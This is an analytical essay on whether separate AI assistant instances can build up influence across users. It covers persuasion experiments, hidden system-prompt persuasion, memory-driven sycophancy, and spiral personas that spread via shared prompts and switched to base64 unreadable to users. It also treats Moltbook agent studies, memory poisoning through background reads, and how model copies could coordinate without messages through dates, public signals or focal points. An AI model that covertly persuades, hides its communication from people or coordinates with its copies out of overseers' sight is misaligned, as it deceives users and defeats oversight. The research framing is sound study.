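For a 2025 *Nature* paper, Hause Lin and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for one of the two. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports how far people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate shifted. The table lists these shifts alongside results from the British experiments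 of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and those of Hackenburg and colleagues, which compared people's views with those of a group that had no persuasive conversation.

| Experiment | Shift right after the conversation, on a 100-point scale | What remained later |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 707 political issues, 2025 | 8.6 to 11.8 points, depending on the model, in the last of three studies | 36% to 42% after a month (first study only) |
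| United States, 2,306 people, before the 2024 election | 3.9 points toward Harris, 1.5 toward Trump | About a third after a month |
| Canada, 1,530 people, before the 2025 election | About 10 points | |
| Poland, 2,118 people, before the 2025 election | About 10 points | |
| Britain, 2026, people who answered a later survey | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

The American figure for what remained comes from David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 papers, quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). Rand also said that roughly one in ten participants in Canada and Poland changed the party or candidate they intended to vote for, compared with about one in 25 in the United States. Americans had presumably already made up their minds about Trump. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports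 that the largest shift came when about 500 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelics, which fits that explanation.

If people lost 60% of the remaining shift in opinion every month, as the one-month results might suggest, about 0.01% would be left after ten months. In the long follow-up in the last row, Hackenburg and colleagues found about 14%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and participants, but most of the shift seems to fade early, while a small part lasts. A formula with a constant rate of fading could therefore somewhat underestimate the maximum effect of repeated conversations.

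So far, a memory full of details about a user seems to make an assistant only slightly more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested three ways of using personal information. The simplest gave the model the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it. The other two also used nine facts, such as age, gender and party, in training. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to the shift in opinion, and no method added more than one point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues likewise found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

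Training and instructions made more difference than personal facts. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size but had different later training moved people by 11.8 and 8.6 points. Telling models to pack their arguments with information raised the average shift from 8.3 points to 10.6. Waldron reports that the model the researchers had optimized most heavily for persuasion produced a 25-point shift among people who initially opposed its position. A provider sets training and instructions once for everybody, whereas silos restrict only the personal facts, which added the least.

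Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the models are persuasive probably because they can make many claims quickly. In their experiments, an AI wrote replies averaging 294 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they limited it to the message length and typing speed of champion debaters, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. If this explanation is right, the advantage comes from the model's general abilities and doesn't depend on knowing the listener well.

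#### A hidden instruction in ordinary use

All of these experiments put people into political conversations, which are rare in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic count from late September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, in which only 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

Velez and colleagues therefore tested a hidden change to the system prompt in conditions closer to everyday life. They built their own assistant, with web search and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters in three states to use it. Participants who already used AI could bring over their preferences. After four weeks of getting used to the assistant, 3,160 people entered the eight-week main experiment. For one group, the system prompt told the assistant to argue against the person's view on universal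 basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had an unmodified assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations over the eight weeks, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The open conversation shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while the hidden instruction shifted it by about 1 point, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7.

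Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. The assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered it, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to make the subject more likely to come up. The message was also weak when it did come up. Sentences mentioning basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Participants whose habits offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys also showed no sign of a growing effect.

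This is good evidence against the simplest fear about slow influence, that a company could slip one line into a prompt and opinion would drift week after week. The result may not carry over to subjects that people bring up often. In a side experiment on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with an assistant instructed to present it favorably. This moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. An assistant that leaned toward a certain kind of product, medical treatment or way of handling quarrels would have more chances to influence people than one with a view on basic income.

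Users also noticed the hidden instruction to some extent, rating the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them. They were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Suspicion may also weaken the message. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT try to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and it was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. A provider with a hidden aim would therefore have to choose between arguing weakly and being easier to catch. An accidental bias doesn't necessarily involve this choice, and may be harder to recognize because it doesn't sound like a deliberate attempt to persuade.

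### Whether memory pulls instances apart

Memory could also counteract the effect of sharing one model. If each assistant adapts to its own user, assistants with identical weights might end up saying quite different things, and their effects on society might cancel out.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), the MIT and Penn State study mentioned earlier, tested part of this. The researchers had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending it 90 queries each on average. They then gave several models either a student's conversation history or a short memory profile drawn from it, and asked for new answers to requests for personal advice. With a memory profile, overly agreeable answers rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1, a later model, showed no significant change, so developers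 may be able to train this fault away. In its account of April 2025, OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Not all of the increase came from knowing the student. Gemini 2.5 Pro became 9% more agreeable, and Llama 4 Scout 15%, when Jain and colleagues gave them long synthetic conversations unrelated to any participant. A long conversation alone was apparently enough to make these models more accommodating.

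Saved notes can also overstate how sure a user was. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the agent in a new one. The notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and the agents relied on it less after the researchers edited the notes. An assistant could therefore record a user's passing suspicion about a coworker as fact, without anyone intending it.

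The memory trial by Akbulut and colleagues found weaker effects on people than these results on models might suggest. Memory did not make participants feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. With memory, they accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions, by 0.17 standard deviations, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and could be due to chance. Feelings of closeness grew over the five days with or without memory.

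#### What cancels out

Whether effects cancel out across users depends on what one measures, and with personal advice they mostly don't. If two people quarrel and each one's assistant tells its user that the other person is to blame, the assistants have taken opposite sides, but both people have become more certain.

*When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) gives a similar example involving an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks as well as talks. The agent, OpenClaw, keeps its long-term notes in a text file. Over about two dozen harmless-looking messages, a user encouraged it to stick to its defaults and carry its behavior over to later sessions and similar tasks. By the end, its notes favored acting directly and asking for confirmation less often. One example can't show how common this is, but many people find requests for confirmation tiresome, so the notes in many silos might well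 drift the same way without planted messages or contact between users.

Mirroring is more likely to cancel out across users when it concerns political opinions, since it pushes the left and the right in opposite directions. Jain and colleagues had students rate explanations of political topics that models had written with and without the students' conversation history. With the history, the explanations moved closer to a student's views, by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 on a 4-point scale, but only when the model had correctly inferred those views. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred them correctly for 71% of the students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%.

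There is also evidence that AI help makes people more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser had people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers tended to rate the stories with AI ideas as better, but those stories also resembled one another more. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favor one side. Those people argued for that side more often and also leaned toward it in a survey afterward.

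A simple formula can hold both tendencies. Let v be a person's opinion, measured from the average of the whole population, and let m be the model's default position on the same scale. Suppose that using the assistant moves people a share h of the way toward m, and that mirroring also pushes them further in their own direction, by a share k of v. The new opinion is

v + h(m − v) + kv = (1 + k − h)v + hm

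Averaged over everyone, v is zero, so mirroring cancels out and only hm, the pull toward the model's default, is left. With h = 0.05 and k = 0.10, people end up 5% further apart, while their average view moves 5% of the way toward the model's position.

Memory would protect people from the shared lean only if it reduced h, for example by making the assistant repeat the user's views instead of its default ones. That may happen to some degree. In about half of the cases, the students in Jain and colleagues' study judged that their history changed how well a political explanation reflected their views. They saw no difference in the rest, so the model's default presumably still mostly determined what the explanation said.

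## Influence carried between users by people and public posts

Memory silos keep an assistant's software from copying one user's notes into another user's session, but the first user can still post those notes on Reddit. A stranger can then paste them into a different assistant, or an assistant can find them in a web search. Either way, text from one silo ends up in another without the provider transferring it.

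Public text can reach many assistants at once. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation into paid services that posted many promotional articles online about a smart wristband that did not exist. Several AI assistants later recommended it as a top choice. Presumably each did so separately, with no record of what the others had told anyone.

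People planned the wristband campaign. Two other cases come closer to AI systems building on their own earlier effects, because AI systems wrote most of the text. In 2025, ChatGPT users passed around prompts and character descriptions they had written with their chatbots. In 2026, AI agents with different owners began reading and posting on Moltbook, a shared message board.

### Chatbot characters that users passed on

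Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post from September 2025, describes what she calls spiral personas. A persona is a character that a language model plays, with a name, a manner and stated wishes. These personas often talked about spirals, recursion and their own awakening. Nearly all of them began in ChatGPT, probably with GPT-4o.

In the typical case, a Reddit user reported in April 2025 that their ChatGPT had woken up. Weeks later the user posted a long manifesto in which the chatbot described its consciousness. The user gradually stopped posting about their earlier interests, and by midsummer the chatbot was writing almost all of the account's comments. Lopez says the order and timing varied a lot, and most of these users did not become psychotic.

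Users and their chatbots also produced text for other people to load. A *seed* is a short prompt meant to bring out a spiral persona in somebody else's chatbot. A *spore* is a longer set of notes that defines a particular persona, so it can reappear in a new chat or on another company's model. Users tested seeds before posting them and shared guides that taught non-technical people how to make spores. Most people kept their spores to themselves as homemade memory, but some published them widely.

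A published spore does part of what a pooled memory would do, since a stranger's assistant can start from notes it did not write. A seed carries less, because it can pass on a way of talking but normally contains nothing about the person it came from.

Another stated purpose of many of the manifestos was to get these ideas into the training data of future models. If a provider trained on enough of this text, ideas from a few users' chats could reach people who had never heard of spiral personas. Lopez reports this aim but no evidence that it succeeded. She recommends that AI companies leave such text out of training.

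#### How good the evidence is

Lopez read hundreds of public accounts, perhaps thousands, mostly on Reddit and without AI help. This is enough to show that seeds and spores existed and that people passed them on, but not how many people loaded a seed or what share of them then posted one.

Lopez also tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, a newer model that people in these communities disliked for being less prone to such personas. A persona of the right sort appeared about half the time. The trial was informal, with no comparison against ordinary prompts, and Lopez was the only judge. Still, it suggests that text written with one model can work on its successor, so replacing the weights may not entirely remove the pattern.

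The launch of ChatGPT's feature for referring to past chats doesn't fit the timing of the boom well, although some users said this memory had contributed. Lopez found almost no cases before January, a few over the next few months, and then a jump right at the start of April, more than a week before the feature launched on April 10, 2025. A model update on March 27 fits better, while the sycophantic GPT-4o update of late April came too late to have started the boom. Lopez considered whether OpenAI had tested the new memory on some users before the launch, but doubted that it had done so on a large enough scale.

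Public posts give only rough dates, since someone may write in April about something that began in March. Lopez is also not entirely consistent, because in a footnote to the same post she attributes the psychosis cases that overlapped with spiral personas to the April 10 memory launch. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post that applies ideas from the biology of parasites, suggests adjusting memory as a countermeasure and cites Lopez's observations in support. On balance, her dates suggest that the shared weights started most cases, though memory may have helped a persona last once it had appeared.

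If the weights started most cases, then similar personas in many accounts need not have spread from one to another. Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases. Some users were upset to find that other people's chatbots had produced insights they believed were theirs alone, and they suspected theft. A common source explains this more simply than copying does. Both seem likely to have played a part, but Lopez's evidence can't show how much each contributed.

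#### Who or what did the spreading

Lopez found only people who posted in public. She could not have found someone who tried a seed, got bored and closed the window, or someone who kept a persona as a private companion. *Persona Parasitology* also warns that mild cases may be missing from the record. Such a sample makes users look more eager to spread the text than they are.

A commenter under Lopez's post objected that she had described the users almost as passive carriers and said little about what they believed. Someone who thinks a conscious being is in trouble has an ordinary reason to post on its behalf. Lopez replied that good motives don't settle whether the relationship harms the person. That is fair, but the commenter seems right about how the text spreads, because beliefs determine who passes it on, and a user who stops believing usually stops posting. Lopez saw this happen, most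 often after the chatbot had told too blatant a lie.

This human check is weaker when people can't read what they are passing on. In one exchange Lopez found, two personas switched to base64, a standard text encoding that is unreadable at a glance. Their users kept the conversation going, presumably without knowing what it was about.

None of this requires the model to have a goal. Chain letters have no goals, yet people used to copy them by the million. *Persona Parasitology* similarly argues that what gets reproduced is a pattern of text, and that the persona is more like a symptom of it. A persona could sincerely plead for peaceful coexistence and still belong to a pattern that harms its users as it spreads. Lopez also considers an unplanned process the most likely explanation, although she thinks many cases look like the deliberate work of an agent.

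### When copying dies out and when it grows

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with a reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases that each case produces. For a seed, a simple version is

R = viewers × adoption rate

Here, viewers are the people who see one user's post, and the adoption rate is the share of them who load the prompt and then post it themselves. Nobody has measured either figure for spiral personas, so the numbers below are illustrative. If each post has 400 viewers, R is 0.8 when 0.2% of them adopt the seed and 1.2 when 0.3% do. The table starts with 100 people posting the seed.

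| Round of copying | New posters, R = 0.8 | Total so far | New posters, R = 1.2 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 33 | 369 | 249 | 993 |
| 10 | 11 | 457 | 619 | 3,215 |
| 20 | 1 | 495 | 3,834 | 22,503 |

With R at 0.8, the total never passes 100 / (1 − 0.8) = 500, but with R at 1.2, it keeps growing until receptive people start to run out. The difference between the two values of R is one extra adopter per thousand viewers, which nobody could notice from a single post.

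Growth slows as fewer receptive people are left to take up the seed. If R starts at 1.2, the rounds stop getting larger once about a sixth of the receptive people have taken it up, because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. The number of receptive people may be small. Lopez thought the people most likely to be affected were heavy users of cannabis or psychedelics, people with a mental illness or brain injury, and people interested in mysticism.

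Moderators can also lower R. If they cut the number of viewers by a third, an R of 1.2 falls to 0.8. On Reddit, moderators of ordinary forums quickly shut down the spiral posts, but users often responded by setting up dedicated forums. These have fewer viewers and presumably a much higher adoption rate, so it isn't clear whether R rose or fell.

A common source can keep new cases appearing even when copying alone would die out. Suppose GPT-4o produces 100 new spiral personas per round without any seed, and copying has an R of 0.8, meaning each persona leads to an average of 0.8 new ones in the next round. New cases then settle at 100 / (1 − 0.8) = 500 per round, five times what the model would produce without copying. If the provider withdraws the model, new cases fall by a fifth each round.

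Something like this may have happened in August 2025. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on August 7 and brought it back a few days later after users campaigned for it. Lopez saw the phenomenon decline noticeably that month, although new cases still appeared. The decline suggests that copying alone could not sustain the number of cases. But a similar decline would be expected if the seeds had spread nothing and GPT-4o had started every case, so it's weak evidence about R.

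Text can also change as it is copied, since people are more likely to repost a version that works. *Persona Parasitology* predicts that some versions would become suited to long private relationships and others to fast public spread. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, the paper would count that as evidence against strong selection. It also notes that there may be too few rounds of copying for much adaptation if each round takes days or weeks and few people take part.

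Influence spread this way is cumulative because each new poster builds on an earlier poster's work. This can happen without any instance knowing how far the text has spread. The spread is also hard to steer, because the assistant that helped write a seed normally never learns who loaded it. A user might report back, or the assistant might search the web for its own phrases, but neither would give it anything like a list of the people affected.

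### Moltbook, a message board for agents

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style board on which AI agents could post, comment and vote while people watched. The agents belonged to thousands of owners, some of whom ran many. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, and each had its own memory files, but the board was shared state open to all of them. Meta bought the company in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

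Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, inspected the setup of one such agent. A timer, which OpenClaw calls a heartbeat, started a session every 30 minutes to four hours. In each session, the agent fetched Moltbook's current instructions, read some posts, and could then vote, comment or post. Under the instructions, agents were to upvote generously and put engaging with others ahead of writing new posts. Moltbook's operators therefore hosted the posts and were also a common source of influence on the agents.

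#### Did the agents change one another?

Ming Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether taking part in Moltbook changed what agents wrote. Their data cover about 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments from the launch to February 8. To compare posts, they converted each into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The average of an agent's lists over a given period roughly represents what it was writing about then.

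The study first measured drift by comparing the average position of the earlier half of each agent's posts with that of the later half, for every agent with at least ten posts. Most agents had moved only modestly, and those that posted most had moved least. The movements had no common direction. Agents were as likely to move away from the board's overall average as toward it, so there was no sign that they were converging on a shared culture.

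The feedback test asked whether agents wrote more of what others had upvoted. Ming Li and colleagues took an agent's posts ten at a time, picked out the best- and worst-scoring 30%, and looked at where the next ten posts went. Their measure was

net progress = (increase in distance from the worst posts) − (increase in distance from the best posts)

If an agent's average moves 0.04 further from its unpopular posts and 0.05 closer to its popular ones, its net progress is 0.04 − (−0.05) = 0.09, and it seems to have learned from the votes. The actual results clustered around zero. They looked almost the same after the researchers shuffled the scores at random, which removes any real connection between votes and later posts.

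The interaction test compared each post by another agent that an agent commented on with about 20 posts the commenting agent had written before the comment and about 20 it wrote afterward. If the exchange had influenced the agent's writing, its later posts should have been more similar to the post it commented on than its earlier ones were, but on average they were not. The results largely overlapped with those for posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

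All three tests are sensible and point the same way, but they could miss small effects. The best 30% of ten posts is only three posts, so each agent's feedback score is noisy. The interaction test needs agents with a long posting history, and in the drift test the busiest agents changed the least. Some of these agents may have been simple scripts. Two accounts wrote about 18% of all comments in the data, and a script that ignores what it reads would pull any average effect toward zero.

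#### Turnover at the top and the search for common reference points

In the second half of the paper, Li and colleagues asked whether any agents became lasting leaders. For each day, they built a network with links from each commenter to the agents it had commented on. They ranked the agents with PageRank, which gives an agent a high score if other high-scoring agents comment on it. They called an agent a "supernode" if it ranked above the largest gap in that day's scores.

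The share of the total score held by the top agents fell sharply after the first few days and stayed low. The number of supernodes stayed in single digits, and they were different agents on different days. The paper doesn't list which agents rose or fell, so one can't tell whether the top places changed completely each day or a few agents kept coming back. The gap rule could also exaggerate turnover, because small changes in closely spaced scores can move the largest gap.

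The researchers then posted on Moltbook themselves. Posing as newcomers, they asked which posts to read, which accounts to follow and what to know about the community. They made 45 posts, asking each of the three kinds of question in three wordings on five forums. Fifteen posts received comments, and five of those had comments that mentioned particular accounts or posts. Only one post received references that were real, and the recommendations in its comments disagreed.

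In a human forum of that size, someone would probably have named a well-known member. But the 30 probe posts that received no answer are weak evidence of what agents would have recommended. About 81% of the posts in the main data had at least one comment, compared with a third of the probes, so the probes seem to have been unusually easy to ignore. The evidence of disagreement therefore rests on only a handful of replies.

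Ming Li and colleagues attribute the lack of stable structure and consensus to "the absence of shared social memory," but they did not test this explanation by giving agents such a memory. Other explanations would also fit their data. The board was less than two weeks old, many accounts may not have been reading at all, and agents may simply have followed their own instruction files.

The same paper describes an exception during those two weeks, when a way of minting new cryptocurrency tokens spread across thousands of posts without stable leaders to organize it. The paper presents this as a sign that agents can coordinate quickly when the available actions are tied directly to rewards. The episode suggests that a simple, profitable routine could spread through the board even though the board did not change what agents usually wrote about.

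#### Hubs without lasting leaders

In other research on Moltbook, *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Lingyao Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found prominent hubs of attention in a snapshot taken about five days after launch. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites work by Feng and colleagues in which Moltbook agents with high karma (many upvotes) held central positions connecting different parts of the network.

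These findings are compatible with high turnover, because a single snapshot can show hubs but not whether they last. The next day's hubs may be different. In Ming Li and colleagues' data, the agent that received the most comments over the whole period got 4,462, about a quarter of 1% of the total.

Activity was far more concentrated than attention. Dube and colleagues calculated that 1% of agents produced 76% of all posts and comments. Most agents were broadcasting, and few exchanges went both ways. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites research by Williams and Ferdinand in which nearly all active agents became connected within a day but replied to one another far less than people do on Reddit or Bluesky.

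*MoltGraph* (2026) reports that comments on Moltbook often set off rapid activity by other agents. This is compatible with the finding that interaction had no effect, because an agent can answer a comment within seconds and still write next week's posts as it would have anyway. Ming Li and colleagues measured only later posts, so their tests would not have detected a burst of replies.

#### People behind the viral posts

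Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a lobster-themed religion and declared humanity obsolete. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, argues that people drove most of this activity. The posts would be good evidence of influence passing between private memories if agents had come up with these ideas and spread them among themselves.

Ning Li's method relies on the heartbeat, the timer that wakes an agent on schedule. An agent that posts on a timer leaves fairly even gaps between its posts, while a person who tells an agent to post does so at odd moments. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's gaps by their average. An agent that posts every four hours, give or take 20 minutes, scores below 0.1. He treated scores under 0.5 as signs of an agent acting alone and scores over 1 as signs of human prompting. Of the 7,807 agents with enough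 posts, 26.5% scored under 0.5, 36.8% scored over 1, and the rest fell in between. The labels are rough because an agent that wakes on schedule but posts only now and then, at random, can score close to 1 without any human help.

He then traced six viral themes to the first agent to post about each. Three themes (consciousness, the religion and cryptocurrency promotion) began with irregular posters. The hostility toward humans began with an agent in the middle group, and the other two themes began with agents that had posted too little to classify. His abstract calls the viral stories "overwhelmingly human-driven," but these results are too weak to support that, because four agents picked at random from his sample would include three or more irregular posters about one time in seven.

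Other evidence supports him better. A security failure took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which suggests that this measure does identify agents with a person attending to them. The failure had also let people post as any agent. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed at the time.

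Four accounts produced 32% of all comments in Ning Li's data, nearly all of them on February 5. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, so one person was probably running all four. Two of the four also produced 18% of the comments in Ming Li and colleagues' larger data set.

Before the shutdown, 17.2% of posts contained the phrase "my human." The phrase appeared in an instruction file that Moltbook supplied to agents, so this is another case where a common source could be mistaken for agents picking up language from one another.

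Li also estimates that human influence halves about every 0.65 steps down a chain of replies. The estimate is based largely on how quickly replies get shorter, so it is weak evidence of whether an idea survived. Replies shortened about as much in threads that regular posters had started.

### Why reading the board changed so little

Dube and colleagues offer a mechanical reason why the agents influenced one another so little. In the agent they inspected, posts from the board entered the input for the current session only. They reached long-term memory only if the agent chose to write something down; otherwise, they were gone by its next heartbeat. Even during the session, a typical post of 200 tokens sat beside about 25,300 tokens of standing instructions, tool descriptions and notes about the agent's identity.

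The board, however, kept every post. Agents read old posts, answered them and reworked them into new ones, so the discussion could develop even if no participant learned anything. Dube and colleagues compare this to an external memory spread across the platform. They suggest testing this by letting agents save what they read and checking whether their behavior then changes permanently, but they have not run the experiment.

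Zhang, Zhao and colleagues came close to running this experiment in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), although they were studying security. They built a private copy of Moltbook, had OpenClaw agents read false posts there during a heartbeat, and later gave the agents a related task in a new session. When nobody had asked the agents to save anything, none of the false claims entered their long-term memory or affected their later answers. When the user had explicitly asked them to save the day's useful findings, 91% of the claims entered memory, and the agents followed them in 76% of the later tasks.

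In ordinary browsing, with one false post among 20, the figures fell to 29% and 18%. All the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5 and an early version of OpenClaw. The experiment stopped at a single reader, so it didn't test whether the agent would have passed the claim on. But it does show that the same post can have a considerable later effect or none, depending on whether the agent keeps a note of it.

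Yu and colleagues studied groups in which agents could pass claims on. Each agent had a private memory, exchanged messages with its neighbors, and could search a simulated web that all of them shared. A few agents had instructions to promote an invented claim. In every round, each ordinary agent searched the web, stated whether it accepted the claim, and updated its memory. If it accepted the claim, it also published an article supporting it. The researchers tried 540 such claims on ten models. In the most susceptible case, 96% of the ordinary agents came to accept them.

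Acceptance of the false claims barely fell after the promoters stopped, because their articles stayed online and the other agents kept their memories. Corrections worked better than advance warnings. The best of these measures cut acceptance from 84.4% to 27.8%, but none eliminated the false beliefs. Acceptance also stayed high in a version where ordinary agents published nothing, so it didn't depend on believers republishing the claims.

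A false claim could spread much more easily in this setting than on Moltbook. The agents had to consider the same claim in every round, and because the claim was invented, the web presumably contained little to contradict it. Agents on a busy board divide their attention among thousands of subjects. The 96% figure is best read as what can happen when every agent keeps considering the same claim and remembers what it concluded.

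Many agents can therefore read a shared record without being changed by it. Moltbook had the pooled state that the pooling premise requires, yet its agents showed almost no lasting effect on one another's writing. For influence to build up, a reader has to keep something from what it read and act on it later. OpenClaw's default settings mostly prevented that on Moltbook, though an owner could undo them with a routine request to save the day's findings. With the spiral personas, people remembered the text, returned to it and reposted it, whatever their assistants' memory settings were.

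## Acting together without a shared record

The pooling premise is hardest to dismiss for a sudden joint move, in which many instances act at the same moment and would fail if only a few did. Persuasion can build up one user at a time, but an instance that made such a move alone would achieve little and might alert people. The instances would apparently have to arrange the move beforehand, and silos give them no way to do so. A well-known result in computer science seems to add to the difficulty, because it shows that even parties who can exchange messages may be unable to arrange a joint attack.

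### Two generals and a messenger

The computer scientist Jim Gray posed the coordinated attack problem in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills above a valley where the enemy is waiting. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless he is certain the other will too.

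General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn. A can't tell whether it arrived, so he waits for a reply. B replies, but he can't tell whether the reply arrived, and he knows that A won't attack without it. B therefore waits for A to confirm the reply, A waits for B to confirm the confirmation, and so on. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) show that no number of messages is enough to coordinate the attack, even if every message arrives.

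The proof works backward from the last message. Suppose some plan guarantees a joint attack once k messages have arrived. Whoever sent the last one doesn't know whether it arrived, so he attacks either way. Under the plan nobody ever attacks alone, so the other general must attack even without that message. The last message therefore made no difference, and k − 1 messages would have been enough. The same reasoning removes the message before it, and eventually all of them. But if no message arrives, B has never heard of the attack and stays in camp, so there can be no such plan. *Common knowledge revisited* states the result that under any correct plan, neither general ever attacks.

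The generals lack *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds only one level. The generals have this problem even though they want the same thing, as *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out. AI instances with a single shared goal would face it too.

The last step of the proof, where no message arrives, depends on Halpern and Moses's stated assumption that the generals had no plan to attack before the night began. Copies of one model don't necessarily start without a plan, so the proof may not rule out coordination between instances in separate silos, even though they have no messenger at all.

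### What can replace the messages

Two generals who had already agreed to attack on the first of May could use a calendar to coordinate without sending any messages. Halpern and Moses prove that unreliable messages can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become common knowledge anyway, but a clock that everyone can see avoids this limit, because at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. They also note that members of a group can start with common knowledge. For example, licensed drivers all know what a red light means, and engineers can put information into every computer in a network before connecting it.

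A model's weights could also let its instances act together without a shared record. If training left a model with a disposition to do something on a certain date, every instance would have that disposition, and the standing instructions for many assistants include the current date. Training would first have to produce the disposition, though, and the instances couldn't postpone the action if circumstances changed. The developer's test copies would also have the disposition, so running one with the date set forward might reveal it.

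A public event can also replace messages. A puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss shows why the event being public matters. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both children already knew this announcement was true, but Alice can now reason that if her forehead were clean, Bob would see no mud and answer yes at once. When he doesn't, she works out that she is muddy too. If the father had told each child separately, without the other noticing, neither could have worked it out.

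News of a war, the signal in Christiano's account of correlated automation failure, is public in this sense, because an instance that reads it can expect other copies to have read it as well. In the 1970s the economist Robert Aumann analyzed arrangements of this kind, now called correlated strategies, in which each player acts on a signal that none of them controls. Traffic lights are the usual example. Consumer assistants would have difficulty using such a signal, because an instance runs only when its user writes something and may not see the news unless it searches the web. The copies would therefore learn of the war hours or days apart.

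The generals' insistence on certainty also matters a great deal. Halpern and Moses say that a plan with a high chance of success is easy to find if the messenger is reasonably reliable. Suppose that A sends three messengers and attacks whatever happens, while B attacks if at least one of them arrives. If the enemy catches each messenger with an independent chance of 10%, A ends up attacking alone on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, such nights. A general who gains W from a joint attack and loses L from attacking alone comes out ahead on average if the chance p that the other joins him satisfies

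p > L / (W + L)

Even if defeat costs 99 times as much as victory gains, he needs only a 99% chance.

Taken strictly, the theorem would rule out coordination that happens all the time. Halpern and Moses show that practical computer networks can't gain new common knowledge, because the exact time a message arrives is always somewhat uncertain. Such networks still coordinate, since few tasks require everyone to act at precisely the same instant. The proof is therefore weak support for the pooling premise. An AI system that would accept a high chance of moving at about the same time doesn't need the common knowledge that the generals can't gain.

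### Copies that give the same answer

People can coordinate without a plan or a signal by choosing whatever stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who win a prize if they separately pick the same number from 1 to 100. Random picks would match one time in 100, but people often choose 1, 50 or 100, so they match much more often.

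Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how well copies of a language model coordinate their answers. They gave 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a color, to 301 people and 16 models. One group only had to give a valid answer, a second had to match an unseen partner's answer, and a third had to give a different answer from their partner's. The models answered in separate sessions with no shared memory.

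| Task | People who gave the same answer | Copies of the same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

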